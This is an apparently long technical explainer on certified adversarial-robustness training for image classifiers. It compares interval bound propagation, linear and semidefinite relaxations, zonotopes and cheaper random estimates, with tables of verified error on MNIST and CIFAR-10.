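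Gowal and colleagues used a larger final radius in training than in testing, and report that this made robustness carry over better to new pictures. On CIFAR-10, the final training radius was 10% larger. On MNIST, the network tested at 0.1 finished training at 0.2, and the one tested at both 0.2 and 0.3 finished at 0.4.

They measured how each ingredient affected verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with ten training runs per setting and three network sizes. The gradual rise in ε was indispensable, because no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy without it. A network that answers "one" to every picture gets the same score, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

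The other ingredients mattered less, and their value depended on the size of the network. Merging the last layer with the margin lowered the median verified error from 30.09% to 26.21% for the small network, but only from 18.32% to 18.03% for the large one. Gowal and colleagues took the small effect on large networks as a sign that a network with enough capacity can adapt until even a cruder bound is tight. These runs used a softplus loss, which penalises each margin separately. Replacing it with cross-entropy helped at every size, and with both changes the median was 24.94% for the small network and 16.33% for the large one.

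### Do the results hold up?

The table gives the verified errors Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018 for their largest network, and the range Zhang and colleagues obtained when they trained the same architecture with three schedules for κ.

| Test set and radius | Standard error | Verified error, IBP alone | Verified error, exact solver | Zhang and colleagues' reruns, IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
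| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 2.75–2.89% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 4.53% | 4.48% | 4.75–6.46% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 8.47–9.76% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 15.01% | 14.88% | 14.80–16.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 55.19–58.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 70.81–72.68% |

The exact solver had ten minutes per picture. If it ran out of time, Gowal and colleagues tried a faster, looser method, and if that failed too, they counted the picture as an error. The figures in that column may therefore be slightly too high.

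These were large improvements at the time. The best earlier verified errors that Gowal and colleagues cite are 3.67% on MNIST at 0.1, 19.32% on MNIST at 0.3 and 78.22% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also list 73.33% for a method tested at 7.65/255, a slightly easier setting.

The two middle columns show how much training tightened the bounds. The solver certified only 48 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and only 16 more on MNIST at 0.3. The bounds remained much looser on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver certified almost six percentage points more of the test images.

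Gowal and colleagues also tracked this tightening in a small network with two inputs. During training, they sampled many points from the box around one training example and compared the spread of their outputs with IBP's bounds. The bounds were very loose at first and moved closer to the true outputs as training continued.

Zhang and colleagues' reruns roughly confirm the MNIST results and the CIFAR-10 result at 2/255, but at 8/255 even their best rerun was more than two points worse than the published 68.44%. Gowal and colleagues told them that this result had needed an additional adversarial training loss based on PGD, which the published formula does not include. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52% by IBP alone and 72.91% with the solver. The earlier method's 73.33% is about the same, so most of the reported improvement at 8/255 did not come from the recipe as published. The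 evidence that training tightens the bounds is unaffected, because IBP and the solver still differ by only 0.61 points.

Later work improved on the original figures. Mao and colleagues used better-tuned IBP training on CNN7 and a modern complete verifier to obtain verified errors of 1.74% on MNIST at 0.1, 6.20% on MNIST at 0.3 and 64.72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from changes that made IBP training more stable.

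### Keeping the intervals under control

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues found two reasons why IBP needed such long training schedules. The first is that the intervals become extremely wide before training begins.

Training starts from random weights, and the usual methods choose their size so that a neuron's value stays about equally large from layer to layer. In a sum of n terms with random signs, most of the terms cancel, so the sum grows only like the square root of n. The radii, however, are sums of absolute values, in which nothing cancels, so they grow in proportion to n. Shi and colleagues calculate that a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by

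(n / 2) × (average absolute weight),

where the factor ½ appears because a ReLU removes half the width on average. With a common initialisation this comes to √n / 4. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per neuron, so it made the intervals about 45 times wider.

The remedy is to draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, and the interval width stays the same on average.

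The second cause is that IBP training switches off too many ReLUs. A ReLU that is off has an interval of zero width, which tightens all the bounds that depend on it, so training tends to push ReLUs into that state. But a ReLU that is off contributes nothing to the classification and passes no gradient back. Batch normalisation counteracts this by centring each layer's intervals on zero before applying a learned rescaling. CNN7 uses it throughout the network, whereas earlier work had used it in only some layers.

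During training, batch normalisation computes its shift and scale from the current batch of images. Shi and colleagues take these statistics from the unchanged images, so the operation is a fixed linear map for the whole box and the interval rule applies. Mao and colleagues later found that published code often implemented this incorrectly. In some programs, the statistics changed between the ordinary and robust loss calculations, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues now fix the statistics once per batch.

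Shi and colleagues also add two penalties while ε is rising. One applies when a layer's average interval width exceeds the input's by more than a set factor. The other applies when either the active or the inactive ReLUs dominate a layer's mean or variance. Both penalties shrink to zero as ε reaches its final value. The next table shows each change's effect on CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs and verified with IBP alone.

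| Training | Verified error |
|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalisation | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 67.01% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 67.63% |
| The same, with both penalties but the old initialisation | 66.34% |
| All changes together | 65.58% |

The new initialisation made the result slightly worse on its own but improved it when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that it also shrinks the variation in the network's outputs, which hurts early on, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary training. They report that the initialisation is more useful in deeper networks, where the explosion is worse.

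Their best run had a verified error of 65.03% after 160 epochs, compared with the 3,200 that Gowal and colleagues had used. The same methods also worked on two kinds of residual network, which contain skip connections, but neither did better than CNN7. Their verified errors averaged 65.91% and 66.91%.

### What theory can promise

None of this guarantees that training will succeed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that it does under the following conditions:

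- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and distinguishes two classes. Training changes only the first layer's weights and leaves the output weights at their random starting values.
- The loss is logistic, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- No two training pictures are multiples of each other, even after any allowed changes.
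- The radius ε is small enough, and the hidden layer is wide enough.

Then, with high probability over the random starting weights, training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training picture. At that point, its bounds work as well as exact ones for deciding which training pictures are robust.

The limit on ε arises because width has two opposing effects. The proof holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and in a wider network training can run for longer before they move too far. The time available grows with the square root of the width. But IBP's loss at the start contains a term proportional to ε times the same square root, and a higher starting loss takes longer to remove. If ε is too large, the time needed grows faster than the time available, and no width is enough. (The theorem's condition on the width has a plus sign where the proof arrives at a minus.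 The minus fits Wang and colleagues' own remark that a larger ε calls for a wider network.)

The theorem covers only radii far smaller than those in use. With d pixels and n training pictures, the limit on ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 × n³). For MNIST, d is 784 and n is 60,000, so the denominator is about 4 × 10²¹. The theorem also applies only to training pictures, so it guarantees nothing about certified accuracy on new ones.

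Wang and colleagues tested the role of ε by training such networks to tell twos from fives in MNIST, keeping ε fixed. At ε = 0.04, the training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden units, the most that their graphics card could hold. At larger values of ε, the networks did no better than guessing. Gowal and colleagues trained networks successfully at ε = 0.4, but they used many layers and gradually increased ε during training, neither of which the theorem covers.

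## How do linear relaxations give tighter bounds than intervals?

IBP's bounds are loose because they don't account for the inputs that neurons share. A linear relaxation keeps the linear layers as formulas and replaces only the ReLUs, each with a straight line above and one below. A shared pixel's contributions can then cancel, as the middle pixel's do in the three-pixel network. Wong and Kolter built a training method on this idea in 2018.

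### A convex set around the reachable outputs

As the picture varies over the whole box, the network produces a set of logit lists that Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope. The picture is robust if the true class has the highest logit at every point of this set. But the ReLUs usually make the set non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave it, and finding the lowest margin over such a set is hard. Wong and Kolter therefore enclose it in a larger convex set. If the true class has the highest logit everywhere in the larger set, it also does everywhere in the smaller one.

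The linear layers need no approximation, so the enclosure depends only on how one treats the ReLUs. Take an unstable ReLU with input t and output s, where t lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Its graph is a line with one bend, and three inequalities enclose it:

s ≥ 0, s ≥ t, s ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow the two arms of the graph. The third is the line that joins the graph's end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A stable ReLU keeps its exact equation, either s = t or s = 0.

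Tjeng and colleagues described a ReLU exactly, using a variable a that had to be 0 or 1. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, their constraints reduce to this triangle. This change turns a search over exponentially many cases into a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the sum is the margin, and the constraints are the limits on the pixels, the equations of the linear layers and the conditions on the ReLUs.

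In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.7. IBP allows any output from 0 to 0.7 with any input in that range, a rectangle with sixteen times the area of the triangle. The minimum of the linear program is 0.05, the true minimum margin. The program is exact here because both outputs have positive weights in the margin, so minimising the margin pushes them down onto the lower sides of the triangle, which coincide with the ReLU. It would push an output with a negative weight up to the sloping top side, where the relaxation has slack.

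The program has a variable for every neuron, and each training picture needs one program for every wrong class, which is far too much for a standard solver. The triangle also requires l and u for every unstable ReLU, and these must be computed first.

### Why no solver is needed

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, whose variables are weights on the constraints of the original. Adding up the constraints with suitable weights gives a lower bound on the quantity to be minimised, and the dual asks for the weights that give the highest one. By a theorem called weak duality, any weights that meet the dual's conditions give a valid bound, even if they are far from the best:

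value of any feasible dual solution ≤ minimum of the linear program ≤ true minimum margin.

Poor weights can make the bound loose but never wrong, so a program can pick weights by a simple rule and skip the solver.

The three-pixel network shows how this works. Mixing s ≥ t and s ≥ 0 in the proportions α and 1 − α gives s ≥ αt, for any α from 0 to 1. Applying this to both ReLUs with the same α gives

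h₁ + h₂ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + α(x₂ − x₃) = α(x₁ − x₃) ≥ 0.2α,

so the margin is at least 0.2α − 0.15. With α = 0 the bound is −0.15, the same as IBP's. With α = 1 it is 0.05, the exact value. If the two ReLUs use different slopes, the middle pixel no longer cancels. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −0.25, which is still sound but worse than IBP's.

### The dual as a network run backwards

Wong and Kolter's central result is that one can compute a feasible dual solution with a single backward pass through a slightly altered network. The pass starts with the margin's coefficients on the logits, which are 1 for the true class, −1 for the other class and 0 elsewhere. It then works back to the pixels:

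- At a linear layer, multiply the coefficients by the transpose of the weight matrix.
- At an active ReLU, leave the coefficient unchanged, and at an inactive one, set it to 0.
- At an unstable ReLU, multiply a negative coefficient by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's top side. Multiply a positive one by any α between 0 and 1.

Ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients, follows the same steps, except that it multiplies by 1 at each ReLU that is on for the given picture and by 0 at each ReLU that is off. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) as well. An unstable ReLU then multiplies every coefficient by the same number, so the whole pass is linear and one set of coefficients gives both the lower and upper bounds.

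Let g be the list of coefficients that reach the pixels. The bound on the margin is then the sum of four terms. (Wong and Kolter's own formula uses the negatives of these coefficients.)

- The first is g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …, the value of the linear formula on the unchanged picture.
- The second is −ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), the most that allowed changes to the pixels can subtract from that value.
- The third adds up each layer's constants, multiplied by the coefficients at that layer.
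- The last is −|l| × |coefficient|, summed over the unstable ReLUs with negative coefficients. It arises because the triangle's top side lies above zero at t = 0. The coefficient here is the one after multiplication by the slope.

For the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, the slope is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The pass starts with coefficients (1, 1) on the two ReLU outputs and multiplies them by the slope to get (0.875, 0.875). At the pixels, the coefficients are (0.875, 0, −0.875), with a zero in the middle because that pixel's contributions cancel. The first term is 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525, the second is −0.2 × 1.75 = −0.35, the constant is −0.15, and the last term is zero because neither ReLU output has a negative coefficient. The bound is therefore 0.025, which certifies the picture, while IBP's bound of −0.15 did not.

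### Finding the limits layer by layer

The same formula gives l and u for the ReLUs, because it can bound any weighted sum of a layer's outputs, including a single neuron. For the first layer, it gives the same limits as IBP, which are exact. Those limits determine the slopes of the first layer's ReLUs, so a pass from each second-layer neuron back to the pixels then gives the second layer's limits. The process repeats for each layer up to the logits.

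Tight bounds early in the network make later bounds tighter, because a ReLU that the bounds show to be stable needs no relaxation. Suppose the margin in the three-pixel network were the input to another ReLU. The backward pass with all signs reversed gives an upper bound of 0.9, so the linear bounds place the input between 0.025 and 0.9, and the ReLU is active. IBP places the input between −0.15 and 1.25, a range that includes zero, so the ReLU is unstable under those bounds.

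The difference can be very large in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter compared the bounds on a random-weight network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.05. One output could range only from 1.81 to 1.85. The linear relaxation came close to this range, while interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47, which is about 600 times as wide. Wong and Kolter concluded that interval bounds were of little use for robust classification, although Gowal and colleagues successfully trained networks on them later that year. The linear relaxation also became much looser at ε = 0.25, because a larger box makes more ReLUs unstable.

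All these bounds take a lot of computation. Wong and Kolter's algorithm runs forwards through the network, carrying one set of numbers for each input value and one for each unstable ReLU. A handwritten MNIST digit has 784 input values and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, so bounding one picture takes about as much work as running the network on hundreds or thousands of pictures, while IBP takes roughly two runs. Wong and Kolter's small MNIST network took five hours to train on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, and they considered the method completely infeasible for pictures as large as those in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

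### Choosing the lower line

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, drop the requirement that the upper and lower lines have the same slope. Their method, CROWN, keeps the top side of the triangle as the upper line. For the lower line s ≥ αt, it picks the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

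½αl² + ½(1 − α)u².

The area between the ReLU's upper and lower bounding lines changes linearly with the lower line's slope, α, so it is smallest when α is either 0 or 1. The best slope is 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise. In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, u is 0.7 and |l| is 0.1, so the slope is 1 and CROWN's bound is 0.05, the exact value.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, a method that uses equal slopes. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that Fast-Lin's relaxation is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's, so the comparison directly tests the adaptive slope. On fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, CROWN's maximum certified radius was on average 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and the calculation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as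 the sigmoid, using a numerical search to find suitable lines.

A better relaxation alone does not make an ordinary network provably robust at a useful radius. The networks in these tests had not been trained to suit the bounds, and their certified radii remained tiny. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average certified radius was 0.00169, less than half of one step in an 8-bit colour value.

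Neither rule for the slope beats IBP in every case. Suppose the margin in the three-pixel network were h₁ + 0.05. At ε = 0.2, IBP gives the exact bound of 0.05, because a ReLU's output is never negative. CROWN replaces h₁ by its input, which can fall to −0.1, and gets −0.05. Wong and Kolter's slope gives −0.0375. The full linear program avoids this problem because it includes both s ≥ 0 and s ≥ t, while a single line cannot enforce both everywhere. Since IBP and the linear relaxations all give sound bounds, a program can compute an IBP bound and a linear one and keep the higher.

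A verifier that checks a finished network has time to search for better slopes. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which treats every α as a variable and raises the bound by gradient ascent. The search can stop at any time because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. According to Melis and colleagues, leading verifiers use convex relaxations like these to speed up a complete search that splits the problem into cases.

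### Zonotopes

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) applies abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to certified training. The technique runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once, using a simple shape that encloses the set. The paper's system, DiffAI, trains networks on the resulting bounds and offers several shapes that trade precision against speed. The simplest is the box, which gives IBP.

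A zonotope is a more precise shape. It describes each neuron by a centre plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, the pixels are

x₁ = 0.7 + 0.2e₁, x₂ = 0.4 + 0.2e₂, x₃ = 0.1 + 0.2e₃,

and the two ReLU inputs are

t₁ = 0.3 + 0.2e₁ − 0.2e₂ and t₂ = 0.3 + 0.2e₂ − 0.2e₃.

Both formulas contain the same e₂, so it cancels when a later layer adds them. Linear layers are therefore exact, and only unstable ReLUs need an approximation.

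DiffAI's hybrid zonotope combines this shape with the box. In the version that Jovanović and colleagues tested, a stable ReLU keeps its formula, while an unstable one is replaced by a new interval from 0 to u, which discards its connection to the pixels. At ε = 0.1, both ReLUs of the three-pixel network are active, so the hybrid zonotope gives the exact bound of 0.25, while IBP gives 0.05. At ε = 0.2, both ReLUs are unstable, and the two methods give the same bound.

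DeepZ, a verifier from Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, keeps more information. It encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds one new symbol for the position between them:

s = 0.875t + 0.04375 + 0.04375e₄.

The second ReLU has the same formula with its own symbol, e₅. Adding the two outputs and setting every symbol to its worst value gives a margin of at least 0.025, the same as Wong and Kolter's bound. This match is expected, since Jovanović and colleagues list the two relaxations as equivalent. DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding errors, so these cannot invalidate its proofs.

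Zonotopes take more computation and memory than boxes for the same reason that Wong and Kolter's bounds do. A box needs two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope needs a coefficient per neuron for every symbol, with one symbol for each input value and more for the unstable ReLUs.

Jovanović and colleagues compared the tightness of these methods on an ordinarily trained convolutional network for MNIST. They measured the share of pictures each method could certify as the radius grew, and took the area under the resulting curve. The scores were 0.73 for IBP, 1.76 for the hybrid zonotope, 3.00 for DeepZ's relaxation and 3.36 for CROWN. The sizes of these gaps depend on the network. They could prove for only a few pairs of methods that one is always at least as tight as the other, as the hybrid zonotope is compared with IBP. When they trained a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, CROWN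 was the only one of the methods that ran out of memory.

### The semidefinite method

At about the same time as Wong and Kolter, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed a different kind of bound. They start from the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the margin can fall by at most

ε × (the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in the box).

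A gradient-based attack uses the gradient at one point at a time. This bound covers the whole box, so masking the gradient near the original image cannot improve it.

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum over the ReLUs, each contributing its weights multiplied by its slope, which is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let every slope take any value from 0 to 1, even in combinations that no picture in the box could produce. They write the sum of the gradient's absolute values as a maximum over signs, one for each pixel. The quantity to maximise is then a weighted sum of products, each of one slope and one sign.

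Maximising such a sum exactly is hard in general, and Raghunathan and colleagues compare it to MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. They use the standard approximation for that problem. The pairwise products of the variables form a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning one with no negative eigenvalues. The approximation maximises over every positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1, including those that no actual slopes and signs could produce. This is a convex problem called a semidefinite program, and its maximum is never below the true one, so the bound on the margin is sound.

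The program depends only on the network's weights, so one program for each pair of classes covers every picture. Ten classes require 45 programs, and a standard solver took about ten minutes on each. Solving them at every training step would be far too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues also use the dual. Any choice of the dual variables gives a sound bound, and the main computation at each step is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They train the dual variables together with the weights.

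The restriction to one hidden layer exists because a table of pairwise products can't directly represent a product of three factors. With two hidden layers, the gradient contains terms that multiply a slope from the first layer, a slope from the second, and the sign.

The three-pixel network has one hidden layer, so all the methods apply to it. The table gives each method's lower bounds on the margin and the radius up to which it can certify the picture.

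| Method | Bound at ε = 0.1 | Bound at ε = 0.2 | Certifies up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.113 |
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.150 |
| Semidefinite method | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.173 |
| Wong and Kolter, DeepZ | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.212 |
| CROWN, full linear program | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| True minimum | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

In this example, all the slack in the semidefinite bound comes from the last approximation. The gradient bound by itself is exact, giving 0.45 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.05 at ε = 0.2. We cannot rank the methods in general from one toy network, and Raghunathan and colleagues point out that neither their bound nor Wong and Kolter's is always tighter.

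Later in 2018, the same researchers removed the restriction on depth. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a new relaxation for any ReLU network, which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it. But the computing time of such methods grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons, and Chiu and colleagues report that they remain prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons.

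Chiu and colleagues have since built the semidefinite idea into linear bounds for a different threat model, which limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm). The allowed pictures form a ball instead of a box. Ordinary linear relaxations first enclose this ball in a box. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. The new bound uses the ball directly and adds only one parameter per layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, it raised certified accuracy from 2.5% to 63.5%. The improvement doesn't carry over to the ℓ∞ threat model, where the allowed set is already a box.

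### What training on the bounds achieved

Every step of Wong and Kolter's calculation is differentiable, including those that compute the limits l and u, so they train as in IBP, by applying cross-entropy to the lower bounds on the margins. Some training runs at ε = 0.1 got stuck, but these converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose gradually over the first half of training.

The convolutional network for MNIST has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. The networks for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) have the same architecture. Ordinarily trained networks had a verified error of 100% on all three datasets.

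| Test set and radius | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, trained on bounds | Error under PGD, trained on bounds | Verified error, trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(Wong and Kolter's abstract rounds the MNIST result to "less than 5.8%", and their text gives 42.09% instead of 40.67% for SVHN.)

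The MNIST bound was close to the exact error. Tjeng and colleagues' exact result at this radius, for what appears to be the same network (its accuracy under PGD is identical), corresponds to an error of 4.38%. The linear bound therefore failed to certify only about 144 test pictures that were in fact robust. Wong and Kolter compared their fixed slopes with the full linear program and found that the fixed slopes loosened the bound very little on the trained network, though much more on random and ordinarily trained ones. Training had left few ReLUs unstable, so the relaxation introduced little error.

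Raghunathan and colleagues' network had a verified error of 35% on MNIST at the same radius, and an error of 4.2% on unperturbed images. Much of the gap between 35% and Wong and Kolter's 5.82% comes from the architecture, because Raghunathan and colleagues' network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and no convolutions. Wong and Kolter also trained a network of that design with their own method to compare the two methods directly.

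| Network with one hidden layer | Error under PGD | Verified error, semidefinite bound | Verified error, linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

On equal terms, the linear method's advantage in verified error shrinks to nine points, and its network does worse under attack. The linear method's main practical advantage was that it extended to deeper convolutional networks.

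Each bound is also almost useless on the network trained for the other, although both networks show considerable robustness under attack. Training can evidently make a network easy to certify by one method while it remains hard to certify by another, so a bound's tightness on ordinary networks is a poor guide to how well it will work on networks trained for it. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the lowest verified error in Mao and colleagues' benchmark is 1.48%, achieved by a method that trains on intervals and attacks, without any linear relaxation.

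## What made the bounds cheap enough for larger convolutional networks?

Wong and Kolter's linear bounds were tight on the small MNIST network they trained, but the computation they required grew roughly with the square of the network's size. Researchers reduced this computation either by using random numbers to estimate the terms that were slow to compute, or by using intervals for the hidden layers and a linear bound only for the outputs.

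### Why the cost grew so fast

Bounding a single margin takes one backward pass. Most of the computation goes into the limits l and u of the hidden neurons, because each neuron needs its own coefficient for every pixel. For one CIFAR-10 image and a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is about 31 million coefficients, and every unstable ReLU in an earlier layer adds another 10,000. Doubling the number of neurons in every layer can quadruple the number of ReLU coefficients.

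The program has to carry a separate vector through the network for each of those pixel values and ReLUs. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) tried this on a single convolutional layer in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. The exact calculation ran out of memory on their graphics card at about 50,000 hidden units.

Each neuron's limits contain the term ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where the g's are the neuron's coefficients on the pixels. A sum of absolute values isn't linear, so computing it seems to require every coefficient separately. If the term used the plain sum g₁ + g₂ + … instead, a program could carry a single vector of ones through the network and get the sum for every neuron at once, because every step is linear. The layers' constants need only one vector each for the same reason.

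### Estimating the sums with random numbers

Wong and colleagues estimate the sum using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Take independent standard Cauchy numbers R₁, R₂, …, multiply them by the coefficients and add them up. The result behaves like a single Cauchy number R, scaled by the sum we want:

g₁R₁ + g₂R₂ + … has the same distribution as (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) × R.

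A standard Cauchy number lies between −1 and 1 half the time, so the median of |R| is 1. The median absolute value of the left-hand side over many sets of random numbers therefore estimates |g₁| + |g₂| + …, the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. Averaging the absolute values would not work, because the mean of |R| is infinite.

In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, Wong and Kolter's coefficients on the pixels were (0.875, 0, −0.875), which have an ℓ1 norm of 1.75. Each set of random numbers gives 0.875 × (R₁ − R₃), and half of these values lie between −1.75 and 1.75.

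The program doesn't need to compute the individual coefficients. It fills r vectors with random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, carries them through the network, and uses the median of the r absolute values at each neuron as its estimate. Most of the experiments used r = 50. Because r doesn't depend on the network's size, the amount of computation grows only linearly with that size. In the single-layer test, the estimate still worked with 4.2 million hidden units and took 0.96 seconds for ten images.

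The unstable ReLUs need one more step because only their negative coefficients loosen a lower bound. The negative part of a coefficient c has size (|c| − c)/2, so the correction for these ReLUs splits into a sum of absolute values, which can be estimated with random vectors, and a plain sum, which can be computed with one vector.

These estimates are rough, with a typical error of about 22% for 50 vectors and 50% for ten, according to the standard formula for the spread of a sample median. An estimate also falls below the true value about half the time, so a bound that uses it is not sound. The estimates still work for training, which only requires a gradient that points in a useful direction on average.

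Wong and colleagues compute the bound exactly for the finished network. This is much easier than exact training because the program doesn't have to store anything for gradients and processes each test picture only once. On the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, training with the exact bound gave a verified error of 4.48%, and training with 50 random vectors gave 4.99%. Even ten vectors gave comparable test results, with each epoch taking less than a minute and under 700 MB of memory, while the original method had needed gigabytes.

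If a network is too large even for one exact calculation per picture, a different estimator gives a bound that holds with high probability. Wong and colleagues work out an example for the small MNIST network, which needs 6,572 estimates. To make all of them valid with 99% probability, they compute each estimate ten times, using 200 random vectors each time, then take the largest result and divide it by 0.78. This takes 2,000 vectors, more than the exact calculation needs for the 784 pixels of a digit and the hundred or so unstable ReLUs of such a network, so the method saves computation only on much larger networks.

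### Handling skip connections

Wong and Kolter derived their bound for a plain chain of linear layers and ReLUs. Wong and colleagues later derived a separate rule, which they call a dual layer, for each operation. A program can assemble these rules into a bound for any architecture, much as automatic differentiation assembles gradients.

In the backward pass, the program carries coefficients back along both routes of a skip connection and adds them. If the connection adds a layer's output to its negative, which IBP bounds loosely, the coefficients 1 and −1 cancel and the bound is exact.

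Batch normalisation fits the scheme if its scale and shift are fixed. But Wong and colleagues found that it loosened their bounds, even when it helped training converge, because centring ReLU inputs near zero makes more ReLUs unstable. Batch normalisation later proved helpful in IBP training.

### What the larger networks achieved

Random vectors and dual layers let Wong and colleagues train networks more than ten times as large as earlier provable networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with the verified error before the standard error.

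| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per epoch | Errors at 2/255 | Errors at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 0.21 million | 48 | 52.75% / 38.91% | 79.25% / 72.24% |
| Large | 62,464 | 2.47 million | 466 | 46.59% / 31.28% | 83.43% / 80.56% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 4.21 million | 1,685 | 46.11% / 31.72% | 78.22% / 71.33% |

The paper cites 80% as the best earlier verified error at 2/255, so even the small network was a large improvement. Making the network larger helped much less. The ResNet, a network with skip connections, took 3.6 times as long per epoch as the large network and reduced the verified error at 2/255 by only half a point. Training it for 60 epochs took about 28 hours. The large network did worse than the small one at 8/255, and also on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

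Wong and colleagues blamed the loss, which multiplies the sum of absolute coefficients by ε and so pushes the weights towards zero. Many filters in their networks became exactly zero, so much of the networks' capacity went unused.

### Cascades

To get around this, Wong and colleagues trained several networks in sequence. After training each one, they removed every training picture it could certify and trained the next on the rest. At test time, they ran each picture through the networks in the same order. The first network that can certify its own prediction gives the answer, and if none can, the cascade gives no certificate.

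For the ResNet at 2/255, the cascade lowered the reported verified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the standard error from 31.72% to 35.93%. At 8/255, the verified error fell from 78.22% to 70.95%. The small MNIST network's verified error at 0.1 fell from 4.99% to 3.13%.

However, the cascade figures are not sound bounds on the error under attack, because each certificate covers a single network while the attacker faces the whole sequence. Suppose the first network labels a picture of a cat "dog" but cannot certify this, and the second network certifies "cat". The cascade outputs "cat" and the picture counts as verified. But a small change may move the picture far enough from the first network's decision boundary for that network to certify "dog", and the cascade then outputs "dog". This cannot happen if all the networks give the original picture the same label, but the procedure doesn't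 check that they do. The single ResNet's 46.11% does not have this problem, so it is the figure to compare with other methods.

### How much cheaper intervals are

IBP needs no random estimates. Gowal and colleagues timed four kinds of training on a small MNIST network, using one graphics card. An epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training (seven PGD steps), and about 120 with linear bounds and 50 random vectors. The random vectors made the linear method's computation grow linearly with network size, but it still took about 34 times as long as IBP.

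The gap can be wider on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues, who reran the IBP experiments, trained an MNIST network with three wide convolutional layers in 17 minutes using IBP, while the projected linear method took 45 hours.

This speed let Gowal and colleagues train a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. They could not scale the linear method beyond their medium network, which had 47,000 hidden units.

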